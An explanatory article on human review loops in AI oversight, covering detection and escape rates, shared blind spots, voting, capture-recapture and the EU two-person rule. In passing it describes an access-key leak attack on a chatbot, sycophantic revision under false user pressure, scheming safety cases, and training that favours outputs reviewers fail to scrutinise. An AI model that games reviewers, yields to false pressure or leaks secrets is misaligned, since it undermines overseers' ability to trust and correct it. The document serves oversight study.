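# Human review loops as a safety mechanism in AI oversight

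## What a human review loop is and where AI oversight uses one

A human review loop is a process in which people check an item, revise or reject it, and check it again until they accept it. In AI oversight, the item is either an AI system's output (such as an answer, code or a proposed action) or a judgement about an AI system (such as the claim that a model is safe to release). Review loops are one form of human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use that term in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* for any means by which people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule an automated system.

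Much AI regulation relies on human review loops. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, calls human review a "load-bearing premise" of current governance, and cites the EU AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. It also argues that review becomes nominal when there is persistently more material than reviewers can read. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, draws a similar distinction between ceremonial and substantive review. Ceremonial review is formal sign-off, while substantive review requires someone to question the evidence and the reasoning, though the two look the same on an organisation chart.

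A loop has five parts: the item, the check, the revision, the acceptance rule, and the person who settles disagreements. The check compares the item with a standard, such as a rubric, a source document or just the reviewer's own knowledge. The acceptance rule sets what must happen before the item leaves the loop. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents, used two reviewers for its test tasks. If either reviewer failed a batch, it went back for revision, and release required clean automated checks and records from both reviewers. When the reviewers disagreed, the team revised the batch and both reviewers rechecked it together, without an arbiter.

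Acceptance rules can be weaker than they sound. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of people reviewing AI-generated product videos, a majority of each ad's reviewers decided the verdict, but 40 of the 120 ads had only one reviewer.

### One answer through three checks

Suppose a housing charity uses an AI system to draft replies to tenants. A tenant asks how to contest a notice to leave. The draft gives a deadline of 28 days, a fee of £50, the tribunal's address and a list of documents to attach. The fee and the list are right, but the real deadline is 21 days, and the address is out of date because the tribunal moved last year. The draft therefore enters the review loop with two errors.

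The first reviewer spots the wrong deadline and misses the address. Her detection rate, the probability that a reviewer notices an error that is present, is one in two on this draft, though a usable estimate would need many drafts. She also objects to the fee, which she remembers as £75. The fee is correct, so her objection is a false alarm. The caseworker who revises the draft corrects the deadline and, trusting the reviewer, changes the fee to £75. This is a revision error, a new error introduced while correcting another.

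The second reviewer looks up the fee, restores it to £50, and also misses the address. The third has no objections and approves. The tenant gets the right deadline and fee but the tribunal's old address.

The escape rate is the share of errors that remain after all checks. Here it is one half if only the errors in the original draft count, and one third if the error that the loop introduced and then removed also counts. The charity's log contains two sound corrections and a final approval, but no entry about the address.

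False alarms waste time, and they can also do harm if someone acts on them. When an AI system revises the work, a reviewer's mistaken objection can lead directly to a new error. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* is about AI agents that damage correct work after a person falsely accuses them of a mistake.

Outside AI, the screening of research abstracts provides a measured detection rate for human reviewers. The randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* scored 24,942 decisions by 280 participants on 2,000 abstracts against two published literature reviews. A single screener detected about 87% of the relevant studies. The participants were looking for relevant studies rather than errors, but a detection rate for errors is calculated the same way. The reference standard was also the work of earlier reviewers, a difficulty discussed below.

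### Who sees whose verdict

In the charity's sequential loop, each reviewer opened a draft that colleagues had already corrected and could see their decisions. A later reviewer can catch an error made in revision, as the second one did with the fee, but may also be influenced by earlier verdicts. When an earlier verdict comes from a machine, the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to contrary evidence.

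*The Competence Shadow* (2026) models what this could do to safety engineers who read an AI system's hazard analysis before doing their own. The model assumes that the AI's framing leaves 80% of the possible failures in view, that the engineers spend 30% of their effort looking for new hazards rather than verifying listed ones, and that they keep 70% of the findings that contradict the AI. Multiplied together, these leave 16.8% of the engineers' independent ability to identify a problem. Assuming that the time available also shrinks to 60% lowers this to about 10%. An engineer who would find a given hazard half the time when working alone would then find it about 5% of the time if the AI had missed it. None of these inputs was measured, so the model shows only that several moderate effects, if they multiply, can remove most of the engineers' independent ability to identify a problem.

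In parallel review, people judge the same item without seeing each other's verdicts. Systematic reviews of research, which try to gather every relevant study on a question, have long used this method. Covidence's *A practical guide Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2025) recommends independent, blinded screening, and asks teams to write down in advance how many people will screen each reference and who will resolve conflicts. *The Competence Shadow* favours the same separation for safety analysis, arguing that it removes the AI's influence during the analysis "by construction rather than by discipline".

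Separating reviewers allows their errors to be independent, meaning that one reviewer missing a problem doesn't change the chance that another will miss it. But separation doesn't guarantee independence. Two people with the same training may have a shared blind spot even if they never communicate. A shared blind spot is a class of errors that most or all reviewers in a loop are unlikely to notice.

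An arrangement that takes less reviewer time sends only the disputed items to a further reviewer. The evaluation of *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a system that writes personalised content, combined this with parallel review. Two reviewers scored 144 records without knowing which version of the system had produced each text. If their scores differed by two points or more, or they disagreed about whether a text broke a rule, the text went to a third reviewer, who saw neither the earlier human scores nor an AI judge's scores. The third reviewer assessed 201 disputed texts and made the final decision on each.

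That design keeps the first two reviewers' opinions from influencing the third, but it also means that nobody rechecks a text that both of them wrongly passed. If the charity's first two reviewers had worked in parallel and both missed the address, there would have been no dispute about it to send to a third.

### Where AI oversight relies on review loops

The labels that developers use to train models come from people's judgements. For example, a rater marks which of two answers is better, and a colleague rechecks a sample of the ratings. Any error they miss becomes part of what the model learns. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop, which they have not measured: tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. This would be a case of selection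 for approval, which means training models or choosing outputs by whether reviewers accept them. Such selection favours the errors that reviewers do not see.

Test questions for evaluating models also go through human review loops, because a faulty question or answer key can make a capable model fail. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes how 14 reviewers checked a collection of test tasks for AI agents in three stages. In the first stage, reviewers accepted tasks, rejected them, flagged them for repair, or escalated them if in doubt. A senior reviewer could handle a task alone at this stage, but tasks given to junior reviewers needed at least two reviews. A panel of three senior reviewers then chose 100 of the more than 110 remaining tasks. Finally, at least two senior reviewers re-examined each of the 100, using records of agents' attempts to check whether failures were real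 or caused by faulty scoring.

In the shortest loops, a person approves an agent's action, such as when a coding agent asks its user for permission to delete a file. Code review takes longer because a developer reads an AI-written change, asks for corrections, and merges the new version into the product when satisfied. Companies like to report how much AI-written code has passed human review, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this volume doesn't show how closely anyone read the code, how many defects got through, or whether the review changed any decisions.

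Reviewers may also examine an argument about a whole model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case from Google DeepMind, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The case argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving its overseers. The reviewers found important gaps when they judged the case by the standard of rigour needed for a deployment decision, though they attributed these to the state of the field rather than to one company. Reviewers can't look up whether a model is able to scheme, the way the charity could have looked up the tribunal's address.

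### A two-person check in EU law

The EU AI Act requires a human review loop for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An example is matching faces on a station camera against a watch list. Under paragraph 5 on the Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

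In this loop, reviewers judge a match, and all of them must accept it before anyone acts on it. The loop needs no arbiter because a single refusal blocks action. Requiring unanimity guards against false matches, but it also lets one mistaken reviewer block a correct match.

The law mostly leaves open the details that determine how much the second person adds. Recital 73, which explains the rule's purpose, says that the two people may come from the same organisation, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that an automatic log of their separate verifications could be sufficient. Neither the rule nor the recital expressly bars the second person from seeing the first one's verdict, so an organisation could plausibly argue that a sequential check meets the duty.

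Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement, but only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Still, a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay.

The duty does not apply yet. The original date for this group of high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market or in service before that date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

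### Agreement and correctness

Convergence is a loop's approach to a stable result over successive rounds. A loop can converge on agreement, when reviewers stop objecting, or on the correct answer, when the errors are gone, and the two are easy to confuse. The charity's loop converged on agreement but not on the correct answer.

Telling them apart requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer as established by something other than the reviewers being tested. In the charity's third check, the reviewer might approve because no error is left or because he cannot see one that remains, and the log would be the same either way. An analyst can't distinguish these cases from the verdicts alone without assuming how the reviewers' errors are related, which is usually what is in doubt.

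Agreement statistics do not solve this problem. The two reviewers in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* initially agreed on 93.2% of release decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Together, these figures imply that the reviewers would have agreed on about 81% of batches by chance. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from making the same mistake.

In the video-ad study, agreement between reviewers rose without a matching gain in correctness. When reviewers could not see the AI judges' findings, one of them marked far fewer scenes as faulty than another did. With the findings on screen, that reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that other reviewers marked on the same ads. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about the product, but labels from people who had not seen the AI's output (blind labellers) supported only 46% of them. If that figure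 held for the findings in the review round, reviewers accepted at least 29 in every 100 findings that blind labellers would have rejected. Blind labellers can also be wrong, so the gap is better evidence that the AI influenced reviewers than of how far their judgments were from the truth.

Panels of AI judges call for similar caution, because deliberation may lead them to converge on an incorrect judgement, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model agreed with all 40 verdicts it re-examined. The paper does not call this verification, since both models might make the same mistakes. Agreement on 40 out of 40 verdicts is also compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 7%.

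Published accuracy figures also often measure agreement with human judgments. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, acknowledges that "correctness" in its experiment means agreement with human-coded labels, some of which may be wrong.

Ground truth has to come from something other than opinion, such as running the code, recomputing the figure from its inputs, or telephoning the tribunal. Experimenters can also create it by planting errors, which means putting them into an item on purpose to measure how well they are detected. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, begins by establishing the answer independently and preserving a verified reference copy. The experimenter then introduces a single known change and compares how well the judge does under neutral instructions and under an explicit request to audit. Because the original has been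 verified, the experimenter also has grounds for calling any other objection a false alarm. Without a verified copy, the experimenter has ground truth only about the planted error, and any other errors in the document stay unknown.

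## How repeated checking reduces errors when reviewers err independently

When reviewers err independently, every extra check removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. If each reviewer has detection rate d and corrects every error they notice, the escape rate after k checks is (1 − d)^k. With d = 0.5, three checks let through 12.5% of errors and seven let through less than 1%. With d = 0.2, it takes 21 checks to get below 1%. In the abstract-screening trial described above, a single screener found about 87% of the relevant studies, so two independent screeners would together miss about 1.7%.

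When reviewers err independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, so a reviewer who misses half of all errors and one who misses a fifth together miss a tenth. If reviewers share a blind spot, each extra check catches fewer errors than this formula implies.

Ferguson and Hardwick (1989), in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, use this kind of model to work out when another reading is no longer worth its cost. In an invented example, a document starts with about ten errors, d is 0.5, each reading costs £30, and each error that escapes costs £40. The first reading finds five errors on average and saves £200, the second saves £100, and the third saves £50. A fourth would save only £25, less than the £30 it costs, so the team should stop after three.

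Ferguson and Hardwick show that if the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for rare, unrelated events), the best proofreading plan fixes the number of readings in advance. In that model, the number of misprints a reader finds carries no information about the number left, so a team has no reason to keep going just because the last reader found a lot.

The formula needs a value for the detection rate d, which teams seldom know. Polya (1976) shows in *Probabilities in Proofreading* how to estimate it from two reviewers' lists. Suppose one proofreader finds 30 misprints and another finds 24, with 20 on both lists. The second proofreader caught 20 of the first one's 30, which suggests that her detection rate is two thirds. If her 24 finds are two thirds of the total, there were 36 misprints. Together they found 34, so about two remain. In general, if the proofreaders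 find A and B misprints, with C in common, the estimated number both missed is (A − C)(B − C)/C.

Polya calls independence "an essential assumption" of this method, which seems to avoid the need for ground truth. When both proofreaders tend to notice the same easy misprints, C, the number they both find, is too high and the estimate of how many remain is too low.

### When corrections fail or add errors

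The escape-rate formula assumes that every detected error is removed. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi call a similar assumption in models of software testing impractical. They point out that most published models of one common type assume that developers fix each fault immediately and add no new ones.

A more realistic model needs two further quantities. Let c be the chance that someone properly fixes a detected error, and n the average number of revision errors per round. If a document has E expected errors before a round, reviewers detect dE of them and revisers fix dcE. The expected number after the round is therefore

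E' = E(1 − dc) + n.

The loop settles when a round removes as many errors as it adds, so that E' = E. Solving for E gives n/(dc).

Suppose a document starts with ten errors, reviewers detect half of those present, revisers correctly fix 90% of the detected ones, and each round adds half an error on average. Each round then removes 45% of the existing errors, and the expected number falls from 10 to 6.0, 3.8, 2.6 and 1.9 over four rounds. With more rounds, it levels off near 1.1. If the errors follow a Poisson distribution, about two thirds of documents at that level still contain at least one.

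A round of the same loop helps only if the document's expected errors are above the settling level. A draft that starts below that level, with an average of 0.5 errors, leaves its first round with almost 0.8, because there is little to fix and the revisers still introduce half an error on average.

Better detection, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9, lowers that level to about 0.62, while halving the number of revision errors lowers it to 0.56. Better detection does get the loop to that level in fewer rounds.

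The model's least certain assumption is that n stays the same in every round. If revision errors arose only from attempts to fix real errors, they would become rarer as the document improved. With one new error for every ten detected, and the other values as before, the expected number of errors would fall by 40% a round and approach zero. The floor comes from changes that people keep making when nothing is wrong. In the housing charity's loop, the caseworker changed a correct fee because of a false alarm, which can happen even in a document with no errors. Requiring reviewers to cite a source for each objection would probably reduce such changes, though it might also discourage some correct objections.

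Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same kind of equation for AI models that repeatedly revise their own answers. Their version tracks accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. CL is the chance that a correct answer stays correct after a round, and CS is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. Accuracy settles at CS/(1 − CL + CS), wherever it started. For example, a model that keeps 95% of its correct answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones would settle at about 86%. It would improve if it started at 60% and get worse if it started at 95%. Accuracy reaches 100% only if the model never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

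Yang and colleagues tested this on eight models and eight datasets. They asked each question again for five rounds and used measurements from a single round of self-correction to predict the whole accuracy curve. The predictions closely matched the results. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, and accuracy rose to 100% when a perfect verifier protected correct answers. These results support the equation for AI models under one simple prompt. People may behave differently, since a reviewer who gets tired or remembers the previous round would not have the constant rates that the equation requires.

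### Majority votes

Some loops put an item to a vote instead of passing it from one reviewer to the next. The classic result on voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, a group chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. The theorem has two assumptions:

- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.
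- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five, and 92% in a group of eleven.

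Condorcet's jury theorem does not require voters to be equally competent. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, cites a 1989 proof that the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if the voters' average competence is above one half. Karge also extends the theorem to voters who may abstain. They first learn how reliable they are from feedback on earlier tasks, and then vote only if they are confident enough. Karge suggests using this to reduce false statements by groups of language models, but the feedback depends on having ground truth for the earlier tasks.

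Competence is a more demanding condition for reviewers than it first appears, because if most items are fine, a reviewer who approves everything is right most of the time but detects nothing. The encyclopedia also gives a version of the theorem that can address this by requiring voters to be right more often than wrong in each possible situation. For a review loop, that would mean being right more than half the time on faulty items and, separately, on correct ones.

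When independent reviewers each catch fewer than half of the faulty items, a majority vote catches even fewer than a single reviewer would. Suppose three reviewers each notice a certain kind of error 30% of the time and each raise a false alarm on 10% of correct items. A majority will object to only 22% of the faulty items. If a single objection is enough to stop an item, the three will stop 66% of the faulty items, but also 27% of the correct ones, compared with about 3% under majority vote. Review loops should therefore act on single objections when reviewers usually miss the errors in question, if the false alarms are tolerable.

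### Reliability amplification

Reliability amplification, a 2016 proposal in AI alignment research, uses voting to make each AI agent more reliable before combining it with others. Otherwise, a system built from many agents can be much less reliable than any one of them. If a decision depends on ten agents, each with an independent 1% chance of failing badly, the decision has almost a 10% chance of going wrong.

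The proposed method uses three agents, each with a small probability ε of failing. They discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose three agents each make a proposal and then vote on which to use, and each agent fails independently with probability ε. Voting can't help if two or more agents fail, which happens with a probability of about 3ε², or 0.03% for ε = 1%. A single failure is more common, with a probability of about 3ε. If the two good agents recognise each other's proposals as good, they can outvote the third, and the overall failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε². If they can't tell good proposals from bad, the system picks the bad one a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to about ε.

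The result therefore depends on agents being able to recognise good answers. This is easy in arithmetic, because two agents that calculate correctly get the same number. But open-ended tasks can have many good answers. If a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among the 100 at random, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1% unless agents can recognise good answers other than their own.

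The agents also need roughly balanced abilities. If the one that fails is far more capable than the other two, it may persuade them or propose something whose flaws they cannot see. The chance that at least one of three agents fails is about 3ε, so consulting three could then be up to three times as risky as relying on one. The same would apply to a panel of humans and an AI system that argues much better than they do.

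A sequence of decisions is even harder, because the first vote may commit the group to a plan that only one agent fully understands. If that agent later fails, the others can't take over unless all three share an understanding of the plan. Discussing the plan to build that understanding also takes time that each agent could have spent on the problem. Reliability amplification is a theoretical argument, and its ε² figure is a best case.

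### Rejecting an output and generating another

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a method that avoids revision errors by replacing rejected outputs instead of revising them. An AI model generates an output and several checkers vote on it. If too few approve, the system discards the output and the model generates a new one, repeating until one passes. Here n is the number of checkers and k is the number of approvals needed, which differs from how the letters are used above.

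If each checker approves an output with probability a, the chance of at least k approvals from n independent checkers is the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) a^i (1 − a)^(n − i). Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers from n. Let G be this chance for a good output, B the chance for a bad one, and b the share of generated outputs that are bad. The failure rate, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are bad, is

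bB / (bB + (1 − b)G).

Watts and Sokol estimate this in two ways. The first estimator uses one average approval rate for all good outputs and another for all bad ones. It tends to be too optimistic, because the bad outputs with the highest approval rates are the most likely to get through. The second avoids this by measuring the approval rate of each output in a sample. For one of their two tasks, the first estimator implies that cutting the failure rate to a tenth adds about 3.8 times the cost of generating an unchecked output. With the second, the figure is about 9.9 times.

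The failure rate can provably fall exponentially as spending on checks rises, provided that some good output has a higher approval rate than every bad one. With enough checkers and a suitable threshold, the output with the highest approval rate is almost the only one that passes. Failures nearly disappear if that output is good, but if it is bad, more checking makes the process select it more reliably.

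Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous. This is a reason to distrust their most striking projection, a failure rate of one in a trillion at 109 or 160 times the cost without checking, depending on the task. They based the projection on samples of 100 and 50 outputs, which would probably not include a rare bad output that checkers tend to approve.

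#### The two tests

In both tests the checkers were AI models, not people. The first test used GPT-4o-mini to generate and check answers to a maths problem. After the model answered, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer, and the model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 runs. The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence could not sway them. In the second test, which used versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, a customer service chatbot had to keep an access key secret, and one attack prompt got it to reveal something about the key in 11 of 50 runs.

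Each test ran until the checkers had accepted 1,000 outputs. In the first, 15.6% of the accepted outputs were wrong, down from 62%, and in the second, 3.2% were unsafe, down from 22%. These are large improvements, though each test covered only one problem or attack.

The paper gives the settings as n = 6 and k = 4, but its predictions do not match those settings. Its formula and approval rates produce the first estimator's published predictions only if three approvals are enough.

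| | Maths problem | Access key |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among accepted outputs | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| First estimator, as published | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Second estimator, as published | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Formula, three approvals needed | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Formula, four approvals needed | 3.7% | 0.35% |

The first test also seems to have required three approvals. Its checkers accepted 1,000 of 2,405 outputs, or 42%. The formula predicts 43% if three approvals are enough and 31% if four are necessary. A change in the definition of k probably explains the mismatch. In an earlier version of the paper, Watts and Sokol (2024) used k for the number of disapprovals that would trigger a new output. Under that definition, with six checkers and k = 4, an output can pass with three approvals. The mismatch does not undermine the formula, but anyone who copies the published settings will get a stricter and more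 expensive filter than the one that produced these results.

The second test's result was also partly luck. The system correctly rejected 136 bad outputs, wrongly rejected one good output, and accepted 32 bad ones. About 15% of the generated outputs were therefore bad, compared with 22% in the earlier sample. The checkers missed 19% of the bad outputs, more than the roughly 8% implied by the first estimator. If 22% of the outputs had been bad and the checkers had missed the same share of them, the failure rate would have been about 5%, above both predictions.

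The method would be expensive with human checkers. The first test used more than 14 checks for each accepted output. Watts and Sokol suggest reducing that number by running checks one at a time and stopping once the outcome is certain. People's judgements would also be harder to keep independent, since a person who sees a second attempt at the same question may remember the first.

### Which items get another check

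In the formulas so far, every item gets the same checks. In practice, organisations have limited staff and must choose which items to recheck. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this choice for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Under a 2025 law, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff recheck cases before benefits are paid.

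The simulation uses errors that government auditors found in real cases, but its figures for AI and reviewer performance are assumptions. It compares three ways to direct the reviewers. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest ones for errors. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. In the second, an AI system flags specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the documents, and a reviewer who spends five minutes on a correct flag fixes the error 80% of the time. The third combines the two. Reviewers check all the flags first and then search the cases that have none.

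Under these assumptions, the combined approach lowers error rates to below 6% in 26 of the 27 states and other jurisdictions where they are high, compared with 25 for risk ranking alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined approach and risk ranking alone succeed, risk ranking typically costs about seven times as much.

However, a weakness of the combined approach is that flagged cases get no ordinary review later, so a flagged error remains if the reviewer fails to correct it. Ordinary review can still catch an error that the AI misses, as long as nothing else in the case is flagged.

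If staff have time for every check, the AI flags and the reviewer fixes 64% of visible errors in cases with no other flags. The AI misses 20% of these errors, and ordinary review then fixes half of those, which brings the total fixed to 74%. The AI flags another 16% that the reviewer fails to correct. Sending those for ordinary review would raise the total to 82%, if the second attempt were independent of the first.

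This is also why reviewers' failures do more damage here than the AI's. The total falls to 58% if the chance of correcting a flagged error drops from 80% to 60%, but only to 68% if the chance of flagging an error drops by the same amount. The pattern is the same in the full simulation, where the drop in correction leaves 24 jurisdictions below the threshold and the drop in flagging leaves 25.

A false flag can do harm in the same way. If the AI wrongly flags a household's rent, reviewers dismiss the flag and never look for the undisclosed job that the AI could not detect.

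Chohlas-Wood also tests a version in which reviewers work through cases in order of risk and give any unflagged part of a case an ordinary check. This brings all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, including the District of Columbia, where the main version narrowly misses it, but it usually costs more. A flagged error that a reviewer fails to correct still gets no second check.

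## Why several reviewers can miss the same error

If three reviewers each notice 72.5% of errors and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.1% of errors. But they could all miss more than four times as many, even without influencing each other, because some errors are harder to notice than others.

Suppose 90% of errors are easy, with a detection rate of 0.8, and 10% are hard, with a detection rate of 0.05. A reviewer then notices 72.5% of errors on average. The escape rate after k checks is the average of (1 − d)^k over all the errors, which here is

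0.9 × 0.2^k + 0.1 × 0.95^k.

With three reviewers this comes to 9.3%, and 92% of the errors that survive are hard ones.

| Reviewers | Escape rate if independent | Escape rate with uneven difficulty | Hard errors among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 35% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 12.6% | 71% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 8.3% | 98% |

In this example, the reviewers miss any particular error independently of one another, but an error that the first reviewer misses is more likely to be a hard one. Hard errors make up 10% of all errors but 35% of those the first reviewer misses. The second reviewer therefore misses 46% of the errors that reach him, although he would miss only 27.5% of a fresh set. Getting the escape rate below 1% takes 45 reviewers, whereas four would be enough if each missed only 27.5% of the errors that reached him.

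If the documents start with 100 errors, the four reviewers find about 73, 15, 3 and 1, so eight remain. The loop's log would be misleading because the falling counts make the documents look nearly clean.

### Separate teams, same mistakes

This model comes from software engineering, where designers hoped to gain reliability by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. They showed that even if the teams never communicate, their programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In a review loop, the error corresponds to the input and the reviewer to the program.

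Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the probability that two programs both fail as the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs. The variance is the excess over what independence predicts. In the reviewing example, the square is 7.6% and the variance is 5.1%, which add up to the 12.6% in the table, allowing for rounding. The variance matters most when failures are rare. In one of the paper's invented cases, a single program fails 0.58% of the time and two programs fail together 0.37% of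 the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts.

When most reviewers would miss an error, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer is. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect when programs vote. In one of their hypothetical cases, reliability peaked at seven programs and fell as more were added.

Littlewood and colleagues recount an experiment, published in 1986, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Groups of three under majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. For review loops, this suggests that shared errors reduce the benefit of extra checks but don't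 necessarily remove it.

### Reviewers who look in different ways

If all reviewers find the same errors hard to catch, adding another reviewer of the same kind helps little. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, where what is hard for one team may be easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. This covariance can be negative, so two different methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

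Suppose the housing charity replaces its third reviewer with someone who looks up every address and date but barely reads the rest. She notices 90% of the hard errors and 40% of the easy ones, or 45% overall, far fewer than the colleague she replaces. Yet the three reviewers together now miss only 3.1% of errors, down from 9.3%.

This works only if her objection alone can stop a draft. Under majority vote, at least one colleague would have to notice the same error, and the three would stop only about 9% of the hard errors. Littlewood and colleagues likewise warn that using different methods can make a two-out-of-three vote less reliable.

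They add that people rarely know the strengths and weaknesses of different methods well enough to choose a complementary pair. A method that fails in different places may fail so often that it is still the worse choice. They saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, so a team would have to measure the benefit.

Methods that look different can also share a hidden input. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on satellite data that used the same constants, including the meanings of status codes. The developers had inferred those meanings from the data and got some wrong, but the two checks could never disagree about a code because they shared its definition. Someone found the errors after taking another look because the results "felt thin". The catalogue's documentation, which defines every code, helped expose them.

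### Estimating the errors that remain

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 12 in common. Polya's overlap method, described above, gives a total of 25. Together the reviewers found 23, so about two remain.

Now suppose the document also contains ten errors in a blind spot that both reviewers share. Their lists and the overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 25, although there are 35 errors and 12 of them remain undetected. Errors that are hard but not impossible to find distort the estimate less. With 100 errors in the proportions used earlier, two reviewers would find about 87 and estimate that four were left, when about 13 would be.

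Software engineers call this capture-recapture, after the method biologists use to estimate animal populations by marking animals and counting how many they catch again. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions on requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, they could be substantially too low, and no version was accurate enough. With four or more, the researchers recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to detect than others. Even that version must estimate the number of hard-to-detect defects from the few that inspectors found.

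El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, point out that a poor estimate of the number of defects can still lead to the right decision. In their example, inspectors find 20 of a document's 30 defects, and the team wants to reinspect any document in which they found less than 57%. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but the team correctly passes the document because the inspectors found 67% of the actual defects. If the team required 70%, however, it would wrongly skip the reinspection, because 20 defects is 83% of the estimated total.

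El Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 conditions and concluded that the best estimator for two inspectors leads to better decisions than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is a weak baseline, although they also cite evidence that few organisations have a set procedure for deciding when to stop inspecting.

*Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a university course, found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. A shared blind spot always lowers the estimate, but other violations of the method's assumptions can raise it, so a team can't correct it by adding a fixed amount.

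### When reviewers rely on each other

Reviewers can also miss the same error because none of them looked for it. A reviewer who expects few errors has less reason to search, and reviewers expect fewer errors when they know that colleagues are checking the same item.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out when searching for errors is worth the effort. In one example, a reviewer checks a brief containing nine figures from company filings. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27 minutes, while a missed error takes 600 minutes to deal with later. A full check is worthwhile if the chance of an error in the brief is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

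Because of this break-even point, a second reviewer can have good reason to approve a brief without checking it. If 10% of briefs contain an error, the first reviewer should check, because 27 minutes of work prevents an expected loss of up to 60 minutes. If she catches 80% of the errors, only 2% of briefs still contain one when they reach her colleague, who would spend 27 minutes to save at most 12. If he skips the check, the log records two reviews, but only one person has checked anything. If the first reviewer also skips it because she counts on him, 10% of briefs go out with an error and two approvals.

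A mistaken belief about the error rate can waste more time than it saves. Lijo models a reviewer who can search for errors indefinitely, with diminishing returns. With the paper's example values, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes.

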